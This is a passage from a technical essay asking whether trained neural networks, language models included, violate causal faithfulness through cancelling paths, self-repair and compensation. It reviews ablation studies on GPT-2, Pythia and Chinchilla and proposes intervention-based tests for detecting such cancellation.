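But none of these forces can remove the paths in the first example, where h always contains A and the output needs S alone. The same can happen in a fully trainable network if a hidden unit serves two purposes. Suppose a second output has the target A + S and, like the first, receives both h and A directly. The network could set h proportional to S and leave A out of the first output altogether. That is not the cheapest solution. Among all the weights that fit both targets exactly, the sum of squares is smallest at approximately

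h = 0.35·A + 1.16·S,

first output = 0.86·h − 0.30·A,

second output = 0.86·h + 0.70·A.

The squared weights sum to 3.53, compared with 3.83 for the best solution that leaves A out of h. A small amount of weight decay therefore favours a network in which A reaches the first output along two paths that nearly cancel. Units in large networks often serve several purposes, so decay may not remove the cancelling paths there either.

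### Why finite training misses the surface

Everything so far about exact cancellation concerns minima, which gradient flow approaches but does not reach in finite time. That leaves room for a defence of faithfulness:

1. If P1 and P2 hold, the unfaithful weights form a null set, meaning a set of measure zero.
2. Gradient flow on a smooth loss is reversible over any finite time. Each endpoint has exactly one starting point, and the map between them is smooth in both directions.
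3. Smooth maps of this kind take null sets to null sets. The starting points from which the weights are unfaithful at time t therefore form a null set too.
4. A random start with a density has probability zero of lying in that set.

So at any finite time, exact cancellation has probability zero. In the version with two weights and no decay, a + u equals 0.6·e^(−4t), which is never zero. Step 2 of the argument fails only in the limit, where a four-dimensional space of starting points collapses onto a two-dimensional surface.

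*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) uses this style of proof for gradient descent with finite steps. A step takes weights x to x − α·∇f(x), where f is the loss and α the learning rate. Suppose the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points, and α is less than 1/L. If a step took two different points to the same place, the distance between them would equal α times the size of the difference between their gradients. That is at most αL times the distance, and αL is less than 1, so a step can't take two different points to the same place. Lee and colleagues show that the step also has a smooth inverse, and therefore takes null sets to null sets in both directions.

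Gradient descent almost never converges to a saddle where the loss curves downwards in some direction. Near such a saddle, the points that converge to it lie on a surface of lower dimension, and tracing that surface back through any number of steps gives only null sets. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to several other optimisation methods.

Because gradient descent is reversible, the weights stay off the surface of exact cancellation at every finite step. But the theorem rules out convergence to saddles, which helps to guarantee that the weights converge to a minimum, and in the example every minimum lies on that surface.

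Deep networks generally have no finite L, so the proof by Lee and colleagues does not apply to them directly. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) proves for linear networks that a gradient step can reach a given null set only from a null set of weights. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, prove the same for networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers, at almost all learning rates. Their theorem allows ReLU units, random batches and learning rates that change during training. They expect the extension to residual connections to be routine, and conjecture that the result holds for recurrent networks. The theorem does not cover optimisers such as Adam, which is commonly used to train language models.

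In the dispute over selected systems, networks trained for a finite time are therefore a case of clustering, since their weights gather ever more tightly around the cancellation surface without reaching it. This is of little use to PC, because by time 5 in the table above, a + u is already about a billionth, far below any practical detectability threshold.

### Exceptions to the null-set argument

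**Special learning rates.** In the two-weight example, each step of gradient descent multiplies a + u by 1 − 4α, so at a learning rate α of exactly ¼, one step makes the paths cancel exactly from any start. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar show that, in general, a step can collapse a region of weight space if the learning rate equals the inverse of a Hessian eigenvalue that is constant over the region, as it is here. This exception matters little in practice, because such learning rates form a null set and the curvature of most networks varies with the weights.

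**Symmetric starting weights.** The initial weights need not have a joint density. Zhou and Ge start their student units in pairs with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so each pair cancels exactly and the network outputs zero on every input. The first training update generally ends this cancellation because it changes both outgoing weights in a pair in the same direction.

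Pruning sets small weights to exactly zero, which removes those connections. It can also undo a cancellation. In the network with two outputs, a threshold of 0.32 would delete the direct weight of −0.30 but keep the weight of 0.35 that carries A into h, so the first output would then depend on A.

A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero on every training example. It then receives no gradient from the loss, so it may stay dead. The parameter settings that produce dead units have positive volume, and training can push a unit into that region. On inputs where the unit stays dead, its edges are effectively removed, even if their weights remain.

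**Finite precision.** A computer stores each weight as one of finitely many numbers, so an exact cancellation can have positive probability. But rounding can stop training just short of it. Near 0.2, single-precision numbers are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At a learning rate of 0.01, each update is 0.02·(a + u), and once a + u falls below about 4 × 10⁻⁷, the update is too small to change the weights. Storing the trained weights at lower precision, as people often do to save memory, would round a and u to exactly opposite values, making the cancellation exact. If the condition involves a product, such as v·a + u = 0, rounding the three weights separately usually leaves a remainder.

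### Errors uncorrelated with features

Training can also give the weights special properties unrelated to cancelling paths. Any exact equation among the weights holds only on a null set, so weights that satisfy one violate P3. But they violate faithfulness only if the equation also forces some dependence to be zero, which we can check for each property.

The first concerns the error o − Y, where Y is the target. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of features z, and training minimises the squared error. At a point where the loss is flat with respect to those weights, as *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) derives,

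E[(o − Y)·z] = 0

for every feature z. If the output also has a trainable bias, the average error is zero, so the error is uncorrelated with every feature. Rearranged, the condition is

cov(o, z) = cov(Y, z).

A feature that is uncorrelated with the target is therefore uncorrelated with the output, even if its weight is large. This produced the cancellation in the first example, where A is a feature with weight −1 and no correlation with S. The condition can produce an extra independence only for features unrelated to the target. For all others, it requires the output to have the same correlation with the feature as the target has. The condition also holds only on the training set, where a feature that is truly unrelated to the target will usually have a small accidental correlation with it.

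The condition creates many more violations if the graph includes the error as a node. Each feature affects the error through the output and is also related to it through the target, and the two contributions cancel. *Error Broadcast and Decorrelation as a Potential Artificial and Natural Learning Mechanism* (Erdogan, Pehlevan and Erdogan, 2025) starts from the stronger fact that the error of the best possible predictor is uncorrelated with every function of the input, and so with every activation in every layer. In the paper's test of an ordinary network with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the average correlation between activations and error fell during training. The paper's own method trains each layer to reduce these correlations directly, and *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) develops it into a more general framework. Most causal graphs of activations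 leave out the error, so these extra zero correlations do not affect them.

### Training for invariance

Some training methods aim to make a network's output or internal features independent of a nuisance variable chosen by the designer, such as the hospital that an X-ray came from. In an experiment in *Meta Learning not to Learn* (2025), two inputs x1 and x2 each mix the nuisance with the factor that matters, and the best representation free of the nuisance is x1 + x2. The nuisance must therefore enter the two inputs with opposite signs, so that its two paths cancel in the sum.

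Invariance training therefore produces extra independences even when the nuisance helps predict the target. Suppose the target in the first example is S + 0.5·A. Ordinary training gives A a total effect of 0.5 on the output. Adding a penalty of 100·(u + v)² reduces that effect to 0.005 with both paths still present, but only an infinite penalty would reduce it to exactly zero.

Methods that edit the features can reach exact cancellation in one step. *Renormaly* (2026), in an overview of the field, mentions LEACE, which computes a linear transformation that erases a concept from a representation. After the transformation, the covariance between the concept and every edited feature is exactly zero on the data used to compute it. Nonlinear dependence can remain, and the features can still correlate with the concept on other data.

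Fairness research has examined the same gap between independence and causal structure. Demographic parity requires a prediction to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) points out that parity can hold even when the causal graph does not imply it. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) decomposes the difference between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects, which can offset one another. Training a classifier for parity may therefore make these effects cancel, which would violate faithfulness.

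### Balanced layers

Gradient flow leaves certain combinations of weights unchanged. In the four-weight example, v² − a² − s² keeps its initial value throughout training. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) derives such conserved quantities for the building blocks of residual networks and transformers, and notes that with weight decay they are zero at the optimum. The weights into and out of a unit are then balanced.

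Balance constrains the weights but does not create an extra independence. In the example, it requires v² = a² + s². The effect of A on the output is v·a + u, which can still take any value because u does not appear in the balance equation. Without decay, the conserved quantity keeps its random initial value, so the weights do not satisfy even the balance equation.

### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues discovered a pattern called neural collapse in the last hidden layer of trained classifiers. The activations for all training examples of one class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible. A common measure is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, a ratio that is zero at full collapse.

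*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best possible weights for deep ResNets and transformers trained with weight decay are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth. The proof assumes that classes are equal in size and, for transformers, that identical contexts always have the same label. Ordinary text violates the second assumption, since the same words can continue in different ways.

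Full collapse produces extra independences. Every last-layer activation is constant given the class, and with two classes, all last-layer activations that vary are perfectly correlated with each other. Both lead to the usual faithfulness violations for deterministic variables, which do not require cancelling paths. Details that do not matter for the class may disappear because paths cancel, weights are zero, or units are inactive.

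Approximate collapse does not create these extra independences, because correlation does not depend on scale. Suppose a last-layer activation equals its class average plus 0.001·B, where B is an earlier activation with variance 1 in each class. Within each class, the last-layer activation has a variance of only one millionth, but its correlation with B is still 1. Trained networks of finite depth collapse only approximately, so we should not expect the extra independences in practice unless the remaining variation is so small that rounding error hides it.

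### A preference for degenerate solutions

Singular learning theory studies models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, as is typical of neural networks. Its main quantity is the *local learning coefficient* of a solution. As *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains, the volume of parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε raised to this coefficient. If the data determine all d parameters, the coefficient is d/2. Each direction in parameter space that the data don't constrain lowers it. Solutions with a low coefficient are called *degenerate*.

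Bayesian learning starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it on the data. *Patterning* (2026) states that, among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient. This preference grows with the number of training examples n. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the difference in free energy, which is the negative logarithm of posterior probability, is approximately the difference between the coefficients times log n.

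In the four-weight example, this preference does not favour cancelling paths over absent ones, even though cancelling paths use weights that could take many other values. Two equations, v·s = 1 and u = −v·a, define the minima, and each contributes ½ to the coefficient, so the coefficient is 1 everywhere on the surface, whether A's paths cancel or are absent. The posterior spreads over the surface according to the prior and the local curvature. As long as the prior has a density, the line a = 0, where the paths are absent, has posterior probability zero.

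With nonlinear units, the theory favours removal over cancellation. Suppose a network has two surplus units, each of which applies tanh to a weighted sum of the same ten inputs. The units have no effect on the output if both outgoing weights are zero. This condition takes two equations, so the coefficient for this part of the network is 1. The units also have no effect if they cancel, which requires all ten incoming weights to match and the outgoing weights to be opposite. This takes 11 equations, so the coefficient is 5.5. With a million training examples, the free-energy difference is 4.5 × ln(10⁶), or about 62. Ignoring constant factors, this corresponds to odds of roughly 10²⁷ to 1 in favour of removal.

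So a preference for degenerate solutions does not by itself produce extra independences by cancellation, and it can make such cancellations much rarer. The learning coefficient also doesn't show which of the two a given network contains. It measures how many directions are free, and it is the same for both in the four-weight example.

It is also uncertain how far the preference applies to real training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory holds exactly for Bayesian learning but does not directly apply to SGD. For example, a Bayesian posterior would almost certainly silence the surplus units, but nothing in gradient descent without weight decay or noise shrinks a pair of them that already cancels.

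## Cancellation and compensation observed in trained networks

Several studies have found components of language models that oppose one another, and components that take over after an experimenter removes another. Three patterns in these findings differ in what they imply for faithfulness:

- **Static cancellation:** opposing contributions sum to zero on ordinary inputs. This can make a cause independent of its effect, which violates faithfulness.
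- **Partial opposition:** one component reduces another's effect without eliminating it. The dependence is weaker but still present.
- **Compensation after damage:** when an experimenter removes a component, others change in a way that makes up for the loss. This hides the component from experiments, but it need not create any independence in ordinary data.

Most of the evidence comes from *ablation*, replacing a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input. The usual outcome measure is a *logit*, the model's score for a possible next token before conversion to a probability.

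Ablation alone can't always distinguish the three patterns. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate this with a toy model in which an input u sets x = u and the output is y = x + f. In the version they call erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. In the version they call self-repair, f is 0 when x = u, and u otherwise. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both versions. In ordinary data, however, x and y are perfectly correlated under self-repair, while y is constant under erasure.

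Whether an offset misleads PC depends on how complete it is and how many inputs are tested. Suppose a component with variance 1 adds its value to a logit, other components cancel a share k of this effect, and unrelated parts of the network add variance 1. The correlation between the component and the logit is 0.71 with no offset, 0.29 at k = 0.7, 0.10 at k = 0.9 and 0.01 at k = 0.99. A thousand inputs are enough to detect a connection that is 90% offset, but at 99% it takes about 40,000 for the correlation to be two standard errors from zero.

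### Opposition on ordinary inputs

The most widespread opposition is between neighbouring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's contribution tended to point against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. The pattern did not appear between layers further apart, or in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

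Opposition is much stronger in some directions than the average suggests. For 50 cases of opposing layers, Patrawala and colleagues computed the later layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the layer responds to small changes in its input. They then examined the responses in the 50 directions in which the earlier layer had written most. These clustered around two values, 0.5 and −1, where a response of −1 means that the later layer subtracts exactly as much as the earlier layer adds.

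This has the structure of the running example. Let X1 be what the earlier layer writes in such a direction, X2 what the later layer writes, and X3 the total after both. X1 then affects X3 directly with coefficient 1 and through X2 with coefficient −1. I know of no closer match to path cancellation in a real language model, but it falls short of showing an independence:

- The responses cluster around −1 without all being equal to it, and a response of −0.9 leaves a tenth of the effect.
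- Each token has its own Jacobian, so a direction that the later layer erases at one token may survive at another. A node in a causal graph needs the same direction on every input.
- Both layers read the earlier residual stream, and this common cause could make X1 and X3 correlate even if X1 had no total effect on X3.

Patrawala and colleagues did not report the correlation between X1 and X3, but they showed that training produces the opposition. In OLMo 7B, a model with public checkpoints, the opposition was absent after 5% of training, visible after 21%, and stronger by the end. Weight decay, which can slowly remove cancelling paths in a toy network, did not remove it.

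Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found a near-perfect balance between two groups of attention heads. The prompts showed four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. The "hierarchical" rules make comparisons, such as whether the sum exceeds 7, and the "modular" rules ask whether the sum is divisible by a certain number. Using three Pythia models, Wang identified "writers", heads that support the correct label, and "cancellers", heads that suppress it. Setting each group's output to zero on 500 new prompts changed the log-odds of the correct label as follows:

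| Rules and model size | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

Only the first row shows nearly complete cancellation. In the others, the cancellers' effect is between 21% and 47% of the writers' effect. Even the first result depends on what replaces the heads' outputs and which prompts are sampled. Replacing the outputs with their averages instead of zero gave a joint effect of −0.17, and zeroing them on five other random samples of prompts gave joint effects between −0.05 and −0.07.

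The balance also holds only on average. The 95% confidence interval for the joint effect in the first row is −0.07 to +0.07, which with 500 prompts implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 across prompts. Removing both groups raised accuracy from 54.6% to 57.6%, which could not happen if they cancelled on every prompt. The heads' roles also depend on the task. When the prompts asked for antonyms, removing the first row's cancellers lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so on that task they supported the correct answer.

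A zero average effect is not the same as independence. If the writers always added 1 and the cancellers always subtracted 1, the groups would balance on every prompt, but neither would transmit any information. Faithfulness would be violated only if something that varies between prompts, such as the demonstrated rule, affected the answer through both groups and the two effects cancelled across prompts. Wang did not test for this.

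Opposing contributions are also so common that they don't, by themselves, suggest that training has tuned anything. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that thousands of components push every token's logit down in every context. A token that the model nearly chose received the same kind of negative push as tokens it was never close to choosing. For a randomly chosen token, the total push down equalled the total push up.

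*AtP* (2024) provides some indirect evidence that the direct and indirect effects of a single component can nearly cancel. It studies attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effects of interventions from gradients, and identifies near-cancellation as one of two common reasons why the method misses important components. For example, if a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9, its total effect is 0.1. If the method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, its estimate of the total will be 0.001. But these effects are for one pair of prompts at a time, and a component whose effects nearly cancel on one pair may have a large total effect on another.

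### Compensation after damage

The best-known case of compensation comes from the Mary-and-John task, in which GPT-2 small predicts who receives a drink. Wang and colleagues had found three "name-mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, "negative" heads that work against it, and "backup" heads that copy the name mainly when the name movers are missing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups compensate. Removing all three name movers reduced the average logit margin between the right and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

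An experimenter who ablated only the name movers would therefore greatly underestimate their contribution. PC would not necessarily underestimate it, because the name movers are active in the data PC analyses. Gong and colleagues averaged over prompts and did not test whether the name movers' activations were independent of the margin.

Backups can also cause a problem for PC without any paths cancelling. Gong and colleagues prove that activations, gradients and single-component ablations can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. If the backup's activation is also constant on ordinary inputs, it is independent of every other variable, so PC gives it no edges. The eight backups in GPT-2 small are not completely dormant, since they contribute 0.57 in the intact model.

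Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows after the name movers are removed. This identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the same method scored only 0.40, so the response depends on which heads are missing. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests on GPT-2 small, which also covered other kinds of head, the score's rank correlation with the measured repair averaged 0.12.

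McGrath and colleagues studied whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they replaced a middle layer's output with its output on other prompts, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. For layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. Part of the compensation came from later attention layers contributing more, and the rest came from late neuron blocks lowering the predicted token's logit less than before. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

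Self-repair is much noisier for single heads on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several models, using a million tokens for most models. Repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect. For some heads with substantial direct effects, such as one in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the network may compensate almost completely for the loss of these heads. The heads are therefore good candidates for a direct test of independence.

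Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the final step. If S is the size of the stream before ablation and S′ its size afterwards, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so normalisation offsets more than half of the loss even though no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Normalisation matters less for the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which kept about 80% of their extra effect when Gong and colleagues held it fixed.

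### Compensation as released opposition

Compensation can also occur because a later component was already counteracting the removed one. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. An observer who expected it to fall by x will record 0.7x of self-repair, although no other component has taken over the early one's role.

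Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then set these neurons to intermediate values as well as reversing them. On their scale, a dose of λ = 1 is the neuron's normal value, λ = −1 is its value on the paired statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They measured how much each later component r contributed to the verdict at each dose, and fitted

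E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ.

Ahmad and colleagues found that each component's contribution changed approximately linearly with λ. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat until λ fell below some threshold. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Patrawala and colleagues saw similar behaviour in whole layers. As they scaled up one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more, in a nearly linear relation.

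A negative slope corresponds to a path from the core neuron through r to the verdict, with the opposite sign to the core's main effect. This path is active on ordinary inputs, so compensation is harder to distinguish from partial opposition than it first seems. The backup heads fit this description, even though they support the right name, because the name movers inhibit them. A name mover therefore has a positive direct effect on the answer and a negative effect through the backups. According to *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), when the name movers copy a name, the backup heads attend to it less and so support it less, while the negative heads attend to it more and so suppress it more. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in this circuit, and the seven that followed their formula all had negative slopes.

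If the responses are linear, the effect of ablating a component is proportional to its total effect in ordinary data. Complete self-repair would then be path cancellation, and the component's correlation with the output could come only from common causes. If the responses are not linear, ablation and observational data can imply different effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of replacing one component's activation includes interactions with the states of other components. These interactions make some components of the Mary-and-John circuit look unimportant and exaggerate the importance of others. They are negligible where the network is nearly linear between the original and the replaced activation.

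The opposition that Ahmad and colleagues measured was far from complete. Reversing the core neurons reduced the verdict margin by 53% to 57%, even though the opposing components could still respond. In Qwen, the most prominent opposing component contributed −5.7, and the margin was still 18.8. A dependence that strong would be easy to detect, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test for it. The figures are averages over roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements per model that the model had judged correctly. The straight-line result comes from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the share with negative slopes may differ for other tasks and components.

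### Why opposition usually stops short

In copy suppression, one component opposes others in a way that helps the model. McDougall and colleagues studied an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. Copy suppression accounts for 77% of the head's effect on general text. In the Mary-and-John task, the two main negative heads suppress the right name, but not enough to change the top prediction. They account for 39% of the self-repair in that task.

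The head in layer 10 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more overconfident. The head's opposition therefore seems to correct predictions that are useful but too strong, and complete cancellation would remove the useful part too. This agrees with the earlier result that, at the minimum of a squared loss, the output must have the same covariance with a feature as the target has. Training should favour complete cancellation only for information that is irrelevant to the target. Removing Wang's cancellers improved accuracy in all six settings, but they are not a clear exception because the Pythia models had not been trained on those artificial rules.

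Most of these studies started from components with a visible influence on the answer, such as heads that copy the right name or neurons that distinguish true statements from false ones. Complete cancellation is least likely in such components. If a nuisance variable entered the network along two paths and its effects cancelled before the output, this kind of search would probably miss it. Patrawala and colleagues compared layers without selecting for influence on the answer, and they found directions with responses near −1. The partial offsets in the other studies are therefore only weak evidence that complete cancellation is rare.

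### A direct test for cancellation

No published study seems to have tested whether trained activations violate faithfulness in this way, by checking whether two activations are independent even though the network connects them. Researchers have built such violations into synthetic data. *TCD-Arena* (2026), which tests causal discovery methods for time series, offsets a direct connection with a path through a third variable and reduces the net effect to zero in steps. This shows how well the methods handle cancellation, but not how often training produces it.

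Independence tests alone could not settle the matter, since a wrong graph fits the data of the running example perfectly. Marx and colleagues note that some cancellations along longer paths do leave detectable traces, for instance if X2 affects X3 only through a fourth variable. In a neural network, the experimenter knows the wiring and can intervene, so a direct test is possible even with three variables:

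1. Choose many pairs of an earlier node P and a later node Y that at least two paths connect. Pick them at random instead of by their influence on the answer, and avoid nodes that other chosen nodes determine exactly.
2. Overwrite P with random values from its normal range, and record how Y responds. Repeat this with the nodes between them frozen at their original values. The first run gives the total effect of P on Y, the second gives the direct effect, and the difference is the effect through the intermediate nodes. Keep the pairs for which both the direct and the indirect effects are clearly different from zero.
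3. Run the unaltered network on ordinary inputs and measure the dependence between P and Y, with a test that can also detect nonlinear dependence. A result that is not significant is not enough to show independence, so report an upper limit. With a million independent inputs, an observed correlation of zero would put the true one within about 0.002 of zero.
4. Repeat the procedure on the untrained network, at several checkpoints and with other random seeds. Some near-cancellations arise by chance in random weights, and the comparison shows whether training makes them more common.

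*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* points out that path cancellation can defeat methods based on interventions as well as those based on independence tests, so the frozen run in step 2 is essential.

In a linear approximation, the covariance in step 3 is

cov(P, Y) = (direct effect + indirect effect)·var(P) + covariance from common causes.

If the total effect and the covariance are both zero, the paths cancel and PC will delete a real edge. If the covariance is zero but the total effect is not, common causes are offsetting a real influence, and PC will make the same error. There may also be pairs whose paths cancel but whose common causes keep them correlated. PC's first round of tests would keep the edge between them, and a study that looked only for zero correlations would miss the cancellation. There could be many such pairs in a transformer, where every component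 reads the same residual stream.

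## What known wiring and interventions can replace

PC relies on faithfulness partly because it must infer the causal order of the variables. In a neural network we already know this order, because an activation can depend only on earlier layers and, in the language models discussed here, on the same or earlier positions in the text. Uhler and colleagues pointed out that when the order is known, we only have to test single coefficients, and cancelling paths no longer matter. That test can fail on a network for a different reason, and interventions can then replace it.

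### One test for each pair

To test for an arrow from Xi to a later variable Xj, we condition on all the other variables that come before Xj. This blocks every path between them except the direct arrow. Any other path that enters Xj through one of its parents is blocked because we condition on that parent. A path that leaves Xj towards later variables must contain a collider that comes after Xj, and it is blocked because we condition on neither the collider nor its descendants.

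In the running example, with a12 = a23 = 1 and a13 = −1, the method tests the correlations between X1 and X2, between X2 and X3 given X1, and between X1 and X3 given X2. All three are far from zero, so the method keeps all three arrows. It does not run the test that led PC to an error, which was between X1 and X3 with no conditioning. The method runs one test per pair of variables, so 10 variables need 45 tests and 64 need 2,016.

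For linear models, a proof in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* shows why nothing can cancel. If β is the coefficient of the arrow and S contains the other parents of Xj, the partial correlation is

β·√(Var(Xi | S) / Var(Xj | S)).

No other path contributes to it. For X1 and X3 this gives −1·√(0.5/1.5) = −0.58. The test also works for the exclusive-or example, where X and Y are independent but become dependent once we condition on Z.

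Knowing the order does not help with hidden common causes, which activations usually have. In the earlier smoking example, we still could not detect the arrow from smoking to disease if we knew that smoking comes first, because the hidden common cause would still offset the effect.

### When nothing is left to vary

The formula divides zero by zero if the other variables determine Xi, as they often do in a network. In the trained example from the section on exact cancellation, A and S are independent inputs, h = A + S, and training leads to the output o = h − A. If the graph contains only A, h and o, then A still has variance ½ given h, its partial correlation with o is −1, and the test finds the arrow from A to o. If we add S to the graph, the test for the arrow from h to o conditions on both A and S. Given both, h is constant, and the data fit o = h − A and o = S equally well.

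The wiring can solve this problem. The output receives no direct connection from S, so we can drop S from the conditioning set and test h given A alone. More generally, if the graph includes everything that feeds into Xj, we need to condition only on the other nodes wired to it. This doesn't help when those nodes are redundant, as the neurons in a block of GPT-2 small are.

Near-redundancy also increases the number of samples needed. Suppose Xi has variance 1, the other variables explain 99.99% of that variance, Xi's coefficient in the equation for Xj is 1, and the noise in Xj has variance 1. The partial correlation between Xi and Xj is then about 0.01, and it takes about 40,000 samples for that to be two standard errors from zero.

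If two units are directly connected, we can read the connection's weight from the model file. A test is more useful for features, or for units several layers apart, where the "direct" effect is the combined effect of all the paths through nodes that the graph leaves out.

### Changing one variable at a time

An experimenter who overwrites an activation creates the variation that the data lack. A hard intervention also disconnects the activation from its causes, including hidden ones, so common causes can no longer offset its effect. But cancelled paths can still hide an arrow:

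| Experiment in the trained example | Change in h | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Raise A by 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Raise h by 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise A by 1, holding h at its original value | 0 | −1 |

Only the last experiment reveals the direct arrow from A to the output.

Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024), in *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, assume that this never happens. Their condition, *interventional faithfulness*, requires that intervening on one variable change another's distribution by more than a threshold ε exactly when a directed path leads from the first to the second. They prove that the condition holds with probability one at ε = 0 if a linear model has suitable noise and its weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. This is the measure-zero argument again, and it still depends on premise P3. The trained example violates interventional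 faithfulness.

Chevalley and colleagues also analyse a weaker assumption, which requires an intervention to have a visible effect only on the variable's children. This allows effects between distant variables to cancel, but the trained example still violates it, because the output is a child of A and does not respond when A is changed. Their algorithm recovers only the causal order, which we already know for a network.

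### Holding the other paths fixed

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler) proposes an assumption that allows for cancellation. B is a *most immediate child* of A if the arrow from A to B is the only directed path between them. In the trained example, h is a most immediate child of A, but the output is not, because A also reaches it through h. Every variable with children has at least one most immediate child, the one that comes first in the causal order, because a second path to it would have to pass through an earlier child.

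The *change set* of an intervention is the set of variables whose distributions change. Intervention-immediacy faithfulness is the assumption that this set includes the most immediate children of the variable the experimenter intervenes on. The assumption must also hold when the experimenter keeps other variables fixed, and then only paths that avoid those variables determine which children are most immediate. Holding h fixed makes the output a most immediate child of A, so the output's distribution must change when the experimenter intervenes on A. The assumption never concerns two paths at once, so it doesn't matter whether they cancel.

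Given this assumption and no hidden common causes, the algorithm has two steps:

1. Intervene on each variable separately, and draw an arrow to every variable that changes. Then add an arrow wherever a chain of arrows already leads from one variable to another.
2. Check each arrow into a variable Vj, working through the variables in causal order. To check the arrow from Vi, hold every other variable that has an arrow into Vj fixed, and intervene on Vi. If Vj does not change, delete the arrow.

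In the trained example, intervening on A changes only h, and intervening on h changes the output. Step 1 therefore draws A → h → o and adds A → o. In step 2, intervening on A with h held fixed changes the output, so the added arrow stays. If A's direct weight had been zero, the output would not have changed, and step 2 would have removed the arrow.

The proof shows that step 1 connects each variable to all its descendants and to nothing else. Intervening on a variable never changes a non-descendant, so no false connections appear. It does change the variable's most immediate children. Any other child can also be reached through an earlier child, and tracing back through earlier children eventually leads to a most immediate one. The proof works backwards from the last variables, so it has already established the connections from that most immediate child onward. In step 2, the variables with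 arrows into Vj include all its true parents. Holding all of them except Vi fixed blocks every path from Vi to Vj except a direct arrow, so intervening on Vi changes Vj exactly when that arrow exists.

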